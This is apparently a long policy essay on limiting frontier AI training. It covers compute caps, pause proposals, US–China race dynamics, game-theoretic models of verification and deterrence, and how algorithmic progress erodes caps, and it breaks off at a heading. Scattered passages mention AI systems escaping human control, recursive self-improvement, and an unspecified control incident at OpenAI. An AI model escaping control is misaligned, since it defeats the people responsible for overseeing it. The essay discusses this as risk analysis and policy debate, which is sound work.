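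Under the draft treaty, companies could keep selling models they had already trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, but no newcomer could train one, which would strongly protect incumbents. California's SB 27 would do the opposite, because it applies only to the biggest spenders on frontier research. Fist, Khan and colleagues propose a sensible test in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*: a policy should not put more cautious companies at a disadvantage or concentrate power in a few companies.

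A long cap could end in a sudden surge, as developers use accumulated chips and better algorithms all at once. People would also have had no chance to get used to the intermediate models that would otherwise have come first. Bostrom describes a worse case, in which the cap lasts until someone can build a dangerous model on consumer hardware, beyond any government's control. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls it a blunder to halt AI and then resume from a worse position.

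One response is to use the chips for other work. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to publish audited figures for how they use their compute and then move much of it away from research on new capabilities. In their example, a company cuts the share for that research from 64% to 19% and raises the share for serving customers from 19% to 51%. The chips stay in use, and the public gets more experience with current AI. But the company still has the chips, so if the rule ended and it went back to 64%, its research compute would more than triple immediately, even if it had bought no new ones.

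Carlsmith has a better answer. He would replace the single pause with safety standards at every new stage of development, and let developers proceed each time they met them. The stored-up chips would then not all come into use on one day, though a sudden collapse of the agreement would still release them all at once.

**Resilience works better.** In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the whole approach of limiting AI development. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly without escaping its control. They regard limits on development as brittle, because a limit offers no protection once somebody gets around it. They argue that governments should put most of their effort into defences such as secure software, which work no matter who built the attacker's model. Kapoor, Bommasani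 and Narayanan restate this position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) and call resilience the most neglected part of a broad set of protections. They expect society to change slowly even if AI improves quickly, because people and organisations take time to adapt.

The case for building better defences instead of imposing a limit is the most constructive of the objections, since those defences would be worth having either way. One weakness of relying on defences alone is that they may not work as well in biology. AI can find and repair flaws in software before attackers exploit them, but Fist and Khan doubt that anyone could prepare for an engineered virus in the same way. They also want heavy spending on resilience, but still think the government should set thresholds in advance, above which it would give companies incentives to shift resources away from the riskiest research.

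The argument's second weakness is that it depends on AI progress staying fairly smooth. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says the framework holds unless there is a break such as recursive self-improvement, which Amodei believes has already begun across the industry. Narayanan would add that no breakthrough inside a laboratory could transform the economy overnight. That is plausible for jobs but less reassuring about cyberattacks, which do not have to wait for organisations to adapt.

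### Objections to a limit that binds only one side

The other main objection applies only if China stays outside the limit. China could then take the lead, which critics think would be worse than the danger the cap was meant to reduce. Anthropic holds that democracies, "not authoritarian regimes", must lead in AI. The worry is years old. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* records the blogger Scott Alexander asking advocates of a slowdown whether they wanted to lose an arms race.

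Carlsmith thinks that people concerned about AI safety have been too reluctant to admit this trade-off. A permanent dictatorship backed by AI would also be a catastrophe, even if a smaller one than extinction. The objection is much weaker against a limit that holds both countries in place, but it still applies, because the country behind would catch up if the two had to share secrets to get new models approved.

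A limit on one side could also push research somewhere worse. Bostrom mentions less cooperative states and covert projects. He also warns that if a cap exempts national security, as governments may well insist, AI development could move from companies to the military, where the public would see less of it. The same could happen under a treaty if each country insisted on its own exemption.

A one-sided limit could still be useful while the United States is ahead, but the objection implies that it can last only for a limited time. Americans who want a longer limit therefore have a strong reason to include China, which may be easier than it sounds if each government would rather hold back as long as the other does.

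### Amodei's middle position

Amodei accepts parts of both cases. He calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build it first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can make it safe. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that developers could not make AI safe. But he thinks AI is now improving too fast for safety work to keep up. In his September essay, he estimates that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

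According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects. Finke puts that lead at about seven months, well short of a year or two. For a longer slowdown, Amodei would need export controls to lengthen the lead, or China to slow down as well. He proposes both, but concedes that some steps of his plan may be much harder than others.

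Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks that slowing a little does not avert the danger at all. He imagines driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon without knowing where the edge is, and argues that the only sensible thing to do is stop the car. He first compared Amodei's plan to slowing to 50 km/h, but changed the figure to 85 after the second essay.

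The size of the delay supports him. Häggström supposes that there are six more generations of models before AI escapes control, and that no progress happens while companies wait. On these generous assumptions, the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require for each generation would add up to 12 to 18 months. But companies would keep doing research with their older models during each wait. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the same rule would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. He still welcomes the rule, and would make the wait longer.

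The fog metaphor makes a better case for a law that stops every developer than for Anthropic stopping alone, because it leaves out Anthropic's competitors. Häggström replies that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do. But if OpenAI and Chinese companies kept going, Anthropic's stopping would delay the disaster only by as much as Anthropic had been speeding it up.

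Lifland wants such a halt. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate a long slowdown. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as possible without falling behind. He and Amodei disagree mainly about how much time safety needs. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than any American lead, so an agreement with China is probably essential. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts his optimism without really arguing for it. The criticism is fair, because so much of Amodei's plan depends on a year or two being enough.

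Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but questions Amodei's other premise, that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, calling the danger "more asserted than demonstrated". A small lead in one area, such as mathematics, drones, factory robots or cyberattacks, need not bring military domination, and national power also depends on things like energy, manufacturing and alliances. Bauschard asks what specific capability one side would have that the other could not counter.

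He also argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that advanced AI may escape human control but treating it as a controllable weapon when he discusses China. The incident that alarmed Amodei happened at OpenAI, and he reports milder ones at Anthropic, which weakens his claim that American companies are "carefully preventing" risks that Chinese companies will run.

Bauschard raises a risk of racing that is missing from Amodei's argument. If China's leaders believed that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage, they might act first, for instance by attacking Taiwan. The more decisive AI is, the more dangerous it becomes for either country to get far ahead. But Bauschard does not show that a Chinese lead would be harmless. An AI that could disable another country's defences would matter enormously, and no government could be sure of seeing it coming.

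## Formal models of when restraint pays

Analysts can use game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to work out when the United States and China would each limit frontier AI training if the other did. Once they have put numbers on what each side wants, they can also roughly estimate how much trust and inspection an agreement would need.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

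A forum post by a philosophy teacher, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, argues that people are usually mistaken when they describe the race this way, as they often do. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In the post's model, the first country to build superintelligence wins, unless the system escapes control, which is a catastrophe for everyone.

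Suppose winning is worth 10 to a country, losing −10, a catastrophe −90, and a world in which nobody builds 0. Let *p* be the chance that the system escapes control. A country that builds while the other pauses can expect

10(1 − *p*) − 90*p*.

If both build, each has an even chance of winning, so the possible win and loss cancel out, leaving each with an expected payoff of −90*p*. The first table shows the payoffs when *p* is 5%, with A's payoff first in each cell.

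| Prisoner's dilemma (*p* = 5%) | B pauses | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 0, 0 | −14, 5 |
| A builds | 5, −14 | −4.5, −4.5 |

If country B pauses, country A does better by building (5 rather than 0). If B builds, A still does better by building (−4.5 rather than −14). B reasons the same way, so both build and end up worse off than if both had paused. An agreement to pause would need penalties, because each country would want to break it.

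Now raise *p* to 20% and change nothing else.

| Stag hunt (*p* = 20%) | B pauses | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 0, 0 | −26, −10 |
| A builds | −10, −26 | −18, −18 |

This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all help, and who will each catch a rabbit instead if they expect the others to leave. A now does best by pausing if B pauses, but still does best by building if B builds. Both pausing and both building are therefore equilibria, because neither country gains by changing its choice alone. Each country mainly needs assurance that the other has paused.

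The race becomes a stag hunt when building alone has an expected value of zero, which happens at *p* = 10% in this example. In general the threshold is *W*/(*W* + *D*), where *W* is how good winning is and *D* is how bad a catastrophe is. If a catastrophe is 99 times as bad as winning is good, a 1% risk is enough. The threshold doesn't depend on how bad losing would be, because a country that trusts its rival to pause is in no danger of losing.

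A country that expects to win may be in neither game. If the United States thought it had an 80% chance of winning, it would prefer a race to a mutual halt whenever it put *p* below about 6%, while China, expecting to lose, would prefer the halt.

These conclusions depend more on the order of the payoffs than on their size, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns against relying heavily on the specific numbers in such tables. The paper also disputes that racing is in a country's interest, partly because racing makes the rival more likely to race.

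Evidence that would distinguish the two games is hard to find. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he answered "I think so." *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Amodei agreed. These answers fit either game, because both countries prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race in both tables. Better evidence would come from a party that could safely build alone and chose not to, such as a leader that used up its lead on safety work or a government that kept to a limit it could have broken in secret.

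It would also help to know the decision-makers' private risk estimates. Amodei and Elon Musk have publicly put the risk at 10% or more, which makes the race a stag hunt for them if they think a catastrophe is over nine times as bad as winning is good. Xi Jinping has mentioned the risk of losing control of AI in a speech, without estimating it.

### How rivalry reduces safety

The tables offer only two choices, but a developer that races can also choose how much care to take. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model care as something that teams give up to go faster. Each of *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Capability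 mostly decides the race when *μ* is large, but a team can win by skipping precautions when *μ* is small. The teams also have a level of enmity, *e*, which is 0 if they do not mind who wins and 1 if they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning rather than losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut has only added *ε* to the risk of disaster. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

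*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

Extra rivals reduce safety because a team that will probably lose has less reason to make its own victory safe. With *μ* = 2 and enmity *e* = 1, two teams take full precautions, while five teams choose a safety level of 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity among the five would lower the chance of disaster to 20%.

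If everyone can see everyone's capability, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team. It can afford a safety level equal to the lead divided by *e*, because at that level the second team no longer gains by cutting its own safety to overtake. With *e* = 1, a lead of 0.3 means a 70% chance of disaster. The formulas give these risks for *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
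|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Information about capabilities raises the risk because a team that knows it is weak cuts safety to have any chance of winning, and a leader that knows a rival is just behind cuts safety to stay ahead. This result concerns knowledge of how capable rivals are, so it is not an argument against checking whether they have kept to a limit. In practice, though, an inspector inside a data centre might learn both, and governments treat some of that knowledge as a military secret.

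Later work is more favourable to openness. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) finds that public information is usually less risky than private information. In its model, states that discover they are far apart compete less, although states that discover they are close cut safety drastically to win. The paper also finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes a big difference to who wins. Whether openness would calm the race between the United States and China therefore depends on how much the American lead of about seven months affects who wins.

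*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a country that is behind does not use a risky technology until it has caught up, provided that the rivals are only moderately hostile or the country behind is not very capable. The finding is less reassuring for races between highly hostile rivals.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) contains the most direct warning for compute limits. It models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a certain number of firms, all of them race even though each expects the result to do it more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), her university's policy school, that a firm may as well try to win because a catastrophe would hit it whether or not it took part.

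Extra resources always bring advanced AI sooner, but when there are few firms, those resources can also make AI safer because each firm can do more safety work. A rule that only took compute away from a handful of companies could therefore make AI less safe. This is a good reason to prefer limits that protect safety research, such as the AI Futures Project's proposal that companies reserve at least 25% of their compute for it.

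### When companies would slow down on their own

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which followed the same authors' *Racing to Ruin* by two months, models two firms that want only profit and can speed up, slow down or pause whenever they like. Safety research advances at a steady speed *g*, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays within what safety research can handle. Once it goes beyond that, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible, and the risk can grow the further ahead it gets.

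Let *α* be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and *β* the smaller rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. The outcome depends on the hazard, which is roughly the chance of disaster per unit of time if both firms race:

- below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms race and cannot keep up a joint slowdown;
- between that level and (1 − *g*)*α*, racing and pacing are both equilibria;
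- above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is an equilibrium and an all-out race is not.

With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and safety research at half of top speed, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If safety research moved at 90% of top speed, they would fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research makes pacing easier because firms that don't outpace it give up less speed.

What a binding mandate has to do depends on how much danger the firms see. In the middle range, it mainly has to assure each firm that the other will slow down too, and a fairly light law might be enough. If the firms see little danger, the law has to make them act against their interests for as long as it lasts. They may well see too little danger, because firms in this model care about a disaster only for the profit they would lose.

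Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a firm can hide its new models for a time *L*, it can race unnoticed and build a lead of *L*(1 − *g*). With *g* at one half, six months of secrecy allow a lead worth three months of full-speed work, which the rival may never make up. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing therefore lasts only if the period of secrecy is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest using embedded evaluators to shorten it.

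In their earlier model, where stopping is permanent and some firms would never stop, faster news does not always help rivals who distrust each other. In one example, each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. Both firms can still agree to stop together if news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive. So little trust can be enough because racing brings disaster within one unit of time on average. If the news takes between 0.6 and 2.3 units, they race until disaster, because each would rather keep going until it sees the other stop. If the news arrives even faster, one firm can accept the risk of stopping first, since a willing rival would soon follow.

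A training limit is reversible, so in that respect it is probably closer to the later model, but the distrust between Washington and Beijing seems more like that in the earlier one. A modest improvement in monitoring might achieve little between the two governments, or even tempt each to wait for the other.

### How good detection has to be

Wagman (2026), a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that an agreement can work without trust or perfect verification. In Wagman's view, cheating only has to be detectable and have consequences serious enough to make compliance the better choice.

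| What happens to a state | Payoff | What the number stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides keep to the limit | 6 | Slower but safer progress for both |
| It cheats and nobody notices in time | 10 | A lead over its rival |
| It cheats and the other side catches it | 0 | The agreement is gone and it pays a penalty |
| Both sides race openly | 2 | Fast progress with a high shared risk |
| It complies while the other side cheats successfully | −20 | Its rival gains a decisive advantage |

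Let *d* be the chance that the other side detects cheating in time. A state that cheats can expect 10(1 − *d*) + 0 × *d*, compared with 6 if it complies. Cheating does not pay if

10(1 − *d*) ≤ 6, so *d* ≥ 40%.

If AI is more decisive and successful cheating is worth 30, the condition becomes

30(1 − *d*) ≤ 6, so *d* ≥ 80%.

Harsher penalties can make up for weaker detection. If getting caught had a payoff of −10 instead of 0, the two thresholds would fall to 20% and 60%.

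A state also has to want the agreement in the first place. Let *q* be the chance it gives to the other side cheating successfully. Restraint is then at least as good as an open race if

6(1 − *q*) − 20*q* ≥ 2, so *q* ≤ 4/26, or about 15%.

This condition is strict because the state loses far more if it is cheated than it gains if the agreement succeeds. If being cheated had a payoff of −100, the state would have to put the chance of it below about 4%.

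Detection helps with this condition as well, because a state that catches a cheat can start racing again before it falls too far behind. Suppose this gives it 2 rather than −20, and detection works 80% of the time. If *c* is the chance that the other side tries to cheat, restraint is worth

6(1 − *c*) + *c*(0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 20) = 6 − 8.4*c*,

which is at least 2 as long as *c* is below about 48%. With good enough inspection, then, a state could reasonably sign an agreement with a rival that it thought almost as likely to cheat as not.

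### Breakout time sets the deadline

In these calculations, detection counts only if it happens before the cheat has gained a decisive advantage and while the other side can still respond. Suppose a cheat takes four months to build a data centre, the fastest time Finke found, and two more to train a model. If the other side needs a month to respond, it has five months to detect the cheating.

*Racing to Ruin* treats discovery as equally likely at every moment, which is a useful assumption here too. If discovery takes *m* months on average, the chance of making it within five months is 1 − e^(−5/*m*), where e is about 2.718. For an 80% chance, the average must be about three months or less, but for a 40% chance it can be nearly ten.

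A country that trained secretly in a data centre it already had would skip the construction, leaving the other side only one month to notice. To have an 80% chance of noticing in that month, the other side would need an average time to discovery of about 19 days. Inspectors therefore have to watch existing data centres much more closely than they watch for new ones.

The real breakout time could be longer than either figure, because one forbidden model may not bring a decisive advantage, or shorter, if AI systems sped up the research that followed. Nobody has measured it, and a government that expects fast recursive self-improvement will demand much better inspection than one that does not.

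### Sabotage as a deterrent

The example also assumes that a state is punished when it gets caught, but no court or police force can punish the United States or China. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that the two countries deter each other by threatening sabotage, an arrangement they call mutual assured AI malfunction. In Fudenberg and Koh's summary, the threat to sabotage or destroy a rival's data centres could keep the two countries cooperating. The arrangement is attractive because either country could make the threat without a treaty or an international body.

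A threat deters only if the rival believes it. Take the payoffs above and suppose an attack has a 50% chance of stopping a cheat, which would improve the attacker's payoff from −20 to 2. Suppose it also has a chance *w* of starting a war that would be 100 points worse. The attack is worthwhile if

0.5 × 22 > 100*w*, so *w* < 11%.

A cyberattack that is hard to trace might pass that test. A missile strike on American or Chinese territory probably would not.

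Deterrence by sabotage also needs good intelligence as much as a treaty needs good inspection, because a country has to find a secret project before it can sabotage it. Destroying a data centre does not destroy copies of a model stored elsewhere. AI progress is gradual, with no event as unmistakable as a nuclear launch, so a government could attack over a false alarm or strike early for fear of waiting too long. A country that expects sabotage also has a strong reason to bury and scatter its chips, which would make any later agreement harder to verify.

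Plan A's kill switches avoid some of these problems because both countries would consent to them beforehand, though getting that consent may be as hard as negotiating the rest of the deal.

### Throttling trade to get a deal

Economic pressure is a less dangerous threat. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. It concludes that Washington must be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal.

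In the worked example, this threat could get China to sign a deal but would leave it with a strong reason to cheat. Suppose that a deal preserving the American lead is worth only 1 to China, rather than 6. China would then prefer an open race, which is worth 2. If the United States could impose trade losses worth 3 on China for racing, the race would be worth −1 and China would sign. Cheating would still be worth 10(1 − *d*) to China, compared with 1 for complying, so the chance of detection, *d*, would have to be at least 90% to deter it. If the United States also imposed the trade losses whenever it caught China cheating, the figure would fall to about 69%, still well above the 40% needed for the deal worth 6.

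Trade pressure can therefore get China to sign a deal more easily than it can get China to comply with one. The threat also has to be believable, since restricting trade would hurt American companies and China could retaliate. In the example, the United States gains 4 by moving from a race to a deal, so it should not accept a loss of more than 4 to get one.

A month before Goldstein and Salib's article, Thorbecke (2026) argued in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that safety talks should stay separate from the economic contest. She noted that a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster had already warned that such talks could be another attempt to contain China's rise. Trade threats might confirm that suspicion and make Chinese leaders expect bad faith. With *q* already limited to about 15%, there is little room for that expectation.

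The alternative is to make the deal itself worth more. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a deal in which the country that is behind agrees not to pursue one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a deal can be self-enforcing, because each side loses something it values if it cheats. When the rewards of being first are high, however, it works only if the gap between the two countries is neither too large nor too small. By raising the deal's value to China, sharing would make China both more willing to sign and less tempted to cheat, whereas throttling mainly makes it more willing to sign. The United States may need to do some of both, but it will be hard to win support in Washington for an offer that lets China narrow the gap.

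### Whose payoffs?

All these results depend on assumed payoffs. Nobody can observe whether successful cheating is worth 10 or 30 to China, yet changing that value alone from 10 to 30 raises the required chance of detection from 40% to 80%. Models like these help identify which beliefs matter most, but they cannot establish that a particular agreement would hold.

Rivalry may also affect people's choices in ways that payoffs do not capture. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices were faster and earned more immediately, but added to a risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind all pushed people toward unsafe choices, so attitudes to risk alone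 did not explain them. This suggests that warnings about danger may do less to slow a race than evidence that the rival has slowed down. However, the experiment is only weak evidence about governments, and each player faced a private risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm both sides.

Groups within a state or company can also value cheating differently. A government as a whole might value successful cheating at 10, while its armed forces or its leading AI company value it at 30. A 40% chance of detection would then deter the government but not the people most able to cheat. Sanctions make this problem worse because they fall on the whole country, including people who had no part in the decision. But a secret project needs many staff, and some of them may report it.

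It also matters which rivalry drives the race most. Thorbecke thinks American AI companies feel the most pressure from one another, even though they often name China as the reason they cannot slow down. If she is right, a law that bound only American companies would remove more of the pressure than a two-country model implies. The payoffs can also change when national leaders change, so a limit that lasts for years has to suit governments that never agreed to it.

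## Measurements of how far a compute cap holds down capability

Developers learn to get more capability from the same compute, so a compute cap that blocks dangerous models when governments adopt it may later allow them. How soon that happens depends on how fast training methods improve and how much capability developers can gain in ways the cap doesn't restrict.

### How much compute a frontier model takes

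Developers rarely publish the size of their training runs, and outsiders' estimates can be badly wrong. Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. According to backslashN, that figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, and 机器之心 adds that many of the models took far less. Vladimir Nesov had estimated that pretraining an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, took about 50,000 H100s, but he has now halved that figure. He supposes that Anthropic's larger Claude Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and guesses that its next large model, due to start training in January 2027, will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷. If he is right, a ban at 10²⁷ would not have stopped any Claude model so far, and a ban at 10²⁶ would have stopped only the largest.

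Even a training run of 10²⁶ operations would use only a tiny part of the world's AI chips. At 40% of their peak speed, 29,000 H100s could complete it in 100 days. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated that the world's stock at the end of 2025 was equivalent to more than 15 million H100s. The run would use about 0.2% of that stock, which has grown since.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in its sample of large AI clusters and China about 15%. Companies owned about 80% of the sample's computing power. These shares are rough because the sample covers only a minority of the world's capacity. A country with 1% of the 2025 stock of computing power could carry out five training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once. A shortage of chips will therefore not keep either country below that level, so a cap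 has to rely on inspectors knowing what the large clusters are doing.

### How fast better algorithms would erode a cap

Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. Researchers measure it by comparing how much compute it took to train equally capable models from different years. Epoch AI, for example, combines results from many tests into one score, the *Capabilities Index*, and uses data on training compute to estimate how much of the improvement came from larger runs and how much from better software.

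*Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper, estimates that the compute needed to reach a given performance halves every 2 to 22 months or so, which means efficiency grows between about 1.5-fold and 64-fold a year. The paper attributes part of this uncertainty to noisy test data. The threefold annual gain that Scher and colleagues cite for their draft treaty corresponds to halving every seven or eight months, well inside the range.

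Suppose that training efficiency triples every year. After about two years, developers could do as much under a fixed compute cap as they could with ten times the compute at the start, because 3² = 9. If efficiency grew ninefold every year, this would take about one year.

The same arithmetic shows how quickly a small, hidden cluster becomes a threat. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether authorities could find 1,000 chips, so the table gives how long 1,000 H100s would need to train a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today.

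| Start of training | Efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year | Threefold | Ninefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 8 years | 8 years | 8 years |
| In 1 year | 5 years | 2.6 years | 11 months |
| In 2 years | 4 years | 11 months | 5 weeks |
| In 3 years | 2.4 years | 3.5 months | 4 days |

A secret project of this size stays impractical for several years if progress is slow, but becomes practical within two years with ninefold growth. To keep the same protection, governments would have to lower the cap as methods improved, from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ in about two years if efficiency tripled annually. Each reduction would make more computers worth inspecting.

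The ninefold case is threefold progress running twice as fast, and there is some evidence of a speed-up that large. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

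METR measured what the models can do, which also improves when developers use more compute, so its measurement does not establish that efficiency now grows ninefold a year. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot work out how much of the gain came from efficiency and how much from added compute. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks a very large part of the acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently.

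METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI systems helping with the research, which is more worrying for a cap than the number itself. A cap on new training runs would not stop finished models from doing that work, so researchers could keep finding better methods at the faster pace while the cap was in force. This is a good argument for combining a cap with limits on how companies use AI in their own research, as several of the American proposals would.

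### Whether better algorithms need large computers

A cap would hold down capability much better if new methods worked only at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that many past gains came only at large scale. Earlier work had credited better algorithms with a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed the main innovations from small models one at a time and could account for less than a tenfold gain. They estimated from other studies that the innovations they had not tested added less than another factor of ten.

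Most of the missing gain came from the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its advantage over the design it replaced grows with the size of the training run. For small models, efficiency therefore rose less than 100-fold in eleven years, or about 1.5-fold a year, which matches the slowest column of the table.

If future methods behave the same way, a low cap would hold down capability for much longer than the usual threefold figure suggests, because people training below it would miss gains that appear only in larger runs. But the result depends heavily on the transformer, which everyone now has, including anyone who wants to break a limit, and the study ends before the recent advances in reinforcement learning. The study supports a cap, but it doesn't show that the next important method will also need scale.

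*Algorithmic progress in language models* provides weaker support. It found that growth in compute had contributed even more to performance than better algorithms had. A cap would remove that larger contribution. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, and methods that look good in small models sometimes fail in big ones, so a ban on big runs would probably slow the research as well, though by how much is unknown.

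### Gains from reinforcement learning and longer thinking

Developers can make a model far more capable without improving its pretraining. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Anthropic's scores for three OpenAI models with almost identical pretraining loss. On Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, GPT-4o scored 127, o1 scored 142.5 and o3 scored 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. The index is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The best models have recently gained about 16.6 points a year, so the 22-point difference between GPT-4o and o3 is worth about 16 months of frontier progress.

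The later two are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared the progress of reasoning models with that of other models on four measures. On three of them, reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The fourth, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Developers have not focused on those conditions in training. The other three measures lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best, so progress in other areas may be slower.

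How much of this a cap would prevent depends on which compute it counts. Reinforcement learning uses training compute, so a cap on the total would restrict it, and the draft treaty has a separate limit on post-training. But a reasoning model also uses more compute each time it answers a question. A training cap does not limit that compute, so a developer who could not train a larger model could run the existing one for longer on each question or run many copies at once. Epoch AI could not say how much reinforcement learning and the extra compute at the time of use each contributed, because developers expanded both over the same few months.

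Compute may come to limit the growth of reinforcement learning. When reinforcement learning took only a small share of a company's compute, the company could increase it tenfold with little increase in total compute. Once it takes a large share, another tenfold increase requires a much larger total, which a cap would forbid. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted for this reason that growth in METR's time horizon would slow in 2026 or 2027. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. It was then growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold a year before 2024.

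The slowdown had not begun by late November, when METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. Developers were free to increase their compute throughout, so the figure does not measure how fast time horizons would grow under a cap.

### Learning from a stronger model

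A developer can also train a small model on the answers of a larger one, a technique called distillation. The 2025 paper *DeepSeek-R1*, from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, directly compares distillation with reinforcement learning on the same starting model, which had 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). After large-scale reinforcement learning, the model solved 47% of the problems from an American mathematics competition. After training instead on about 800,000 examples prepared with the much larger R1 model, it solved 72.6%. Distillation also took less compute, not counting what DeepSeek had already used on R1.

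Distillation helps followers more than leaders, because somebody has to build the stronger model first. If a cap stopped everyone from training better models, distillation would mostly help others catch up with existing ones. Those models could still be very useful for this, because the draft treaty lets companies keep selling older models above its training limit, and anyone could use their answers to train a smaller model below it. Distillation may help less with work that is harder to check than competition mathematics, where a computer can discard wrong answers.

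### Training across many sites

Spreading a training run over many sites makes a compute cap easier to evade, though it does not make each FLOP more productive. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that several data centres with around 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together. At 40% of peak speed, one centre with 5,000 H100s would need about 19 months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. Ten such centres could do it in about two months if exchanging data did not slow them down.

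They would lose some. The chips in a training run have to share their results constantly, and connections between cities are much slower than those inside a building. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect nevertheless trained a model called INTELLECT-1 on computers spread over three continents. The model has 10 billion parameters and learned from a trillion tokens, or pieces of text. The usual estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token, which gives

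6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² FLOP.

This run would already have needed permission under the draft treaty, but it is more than a thousand times smaller than a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and nobody has publicly shown that the method works at that larger size. A state with its own fast cables between sites would find it easier than volunteers on the internet would. Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors should track chips rather than look for secret buildings, and that they may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

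### How far behind the followers are

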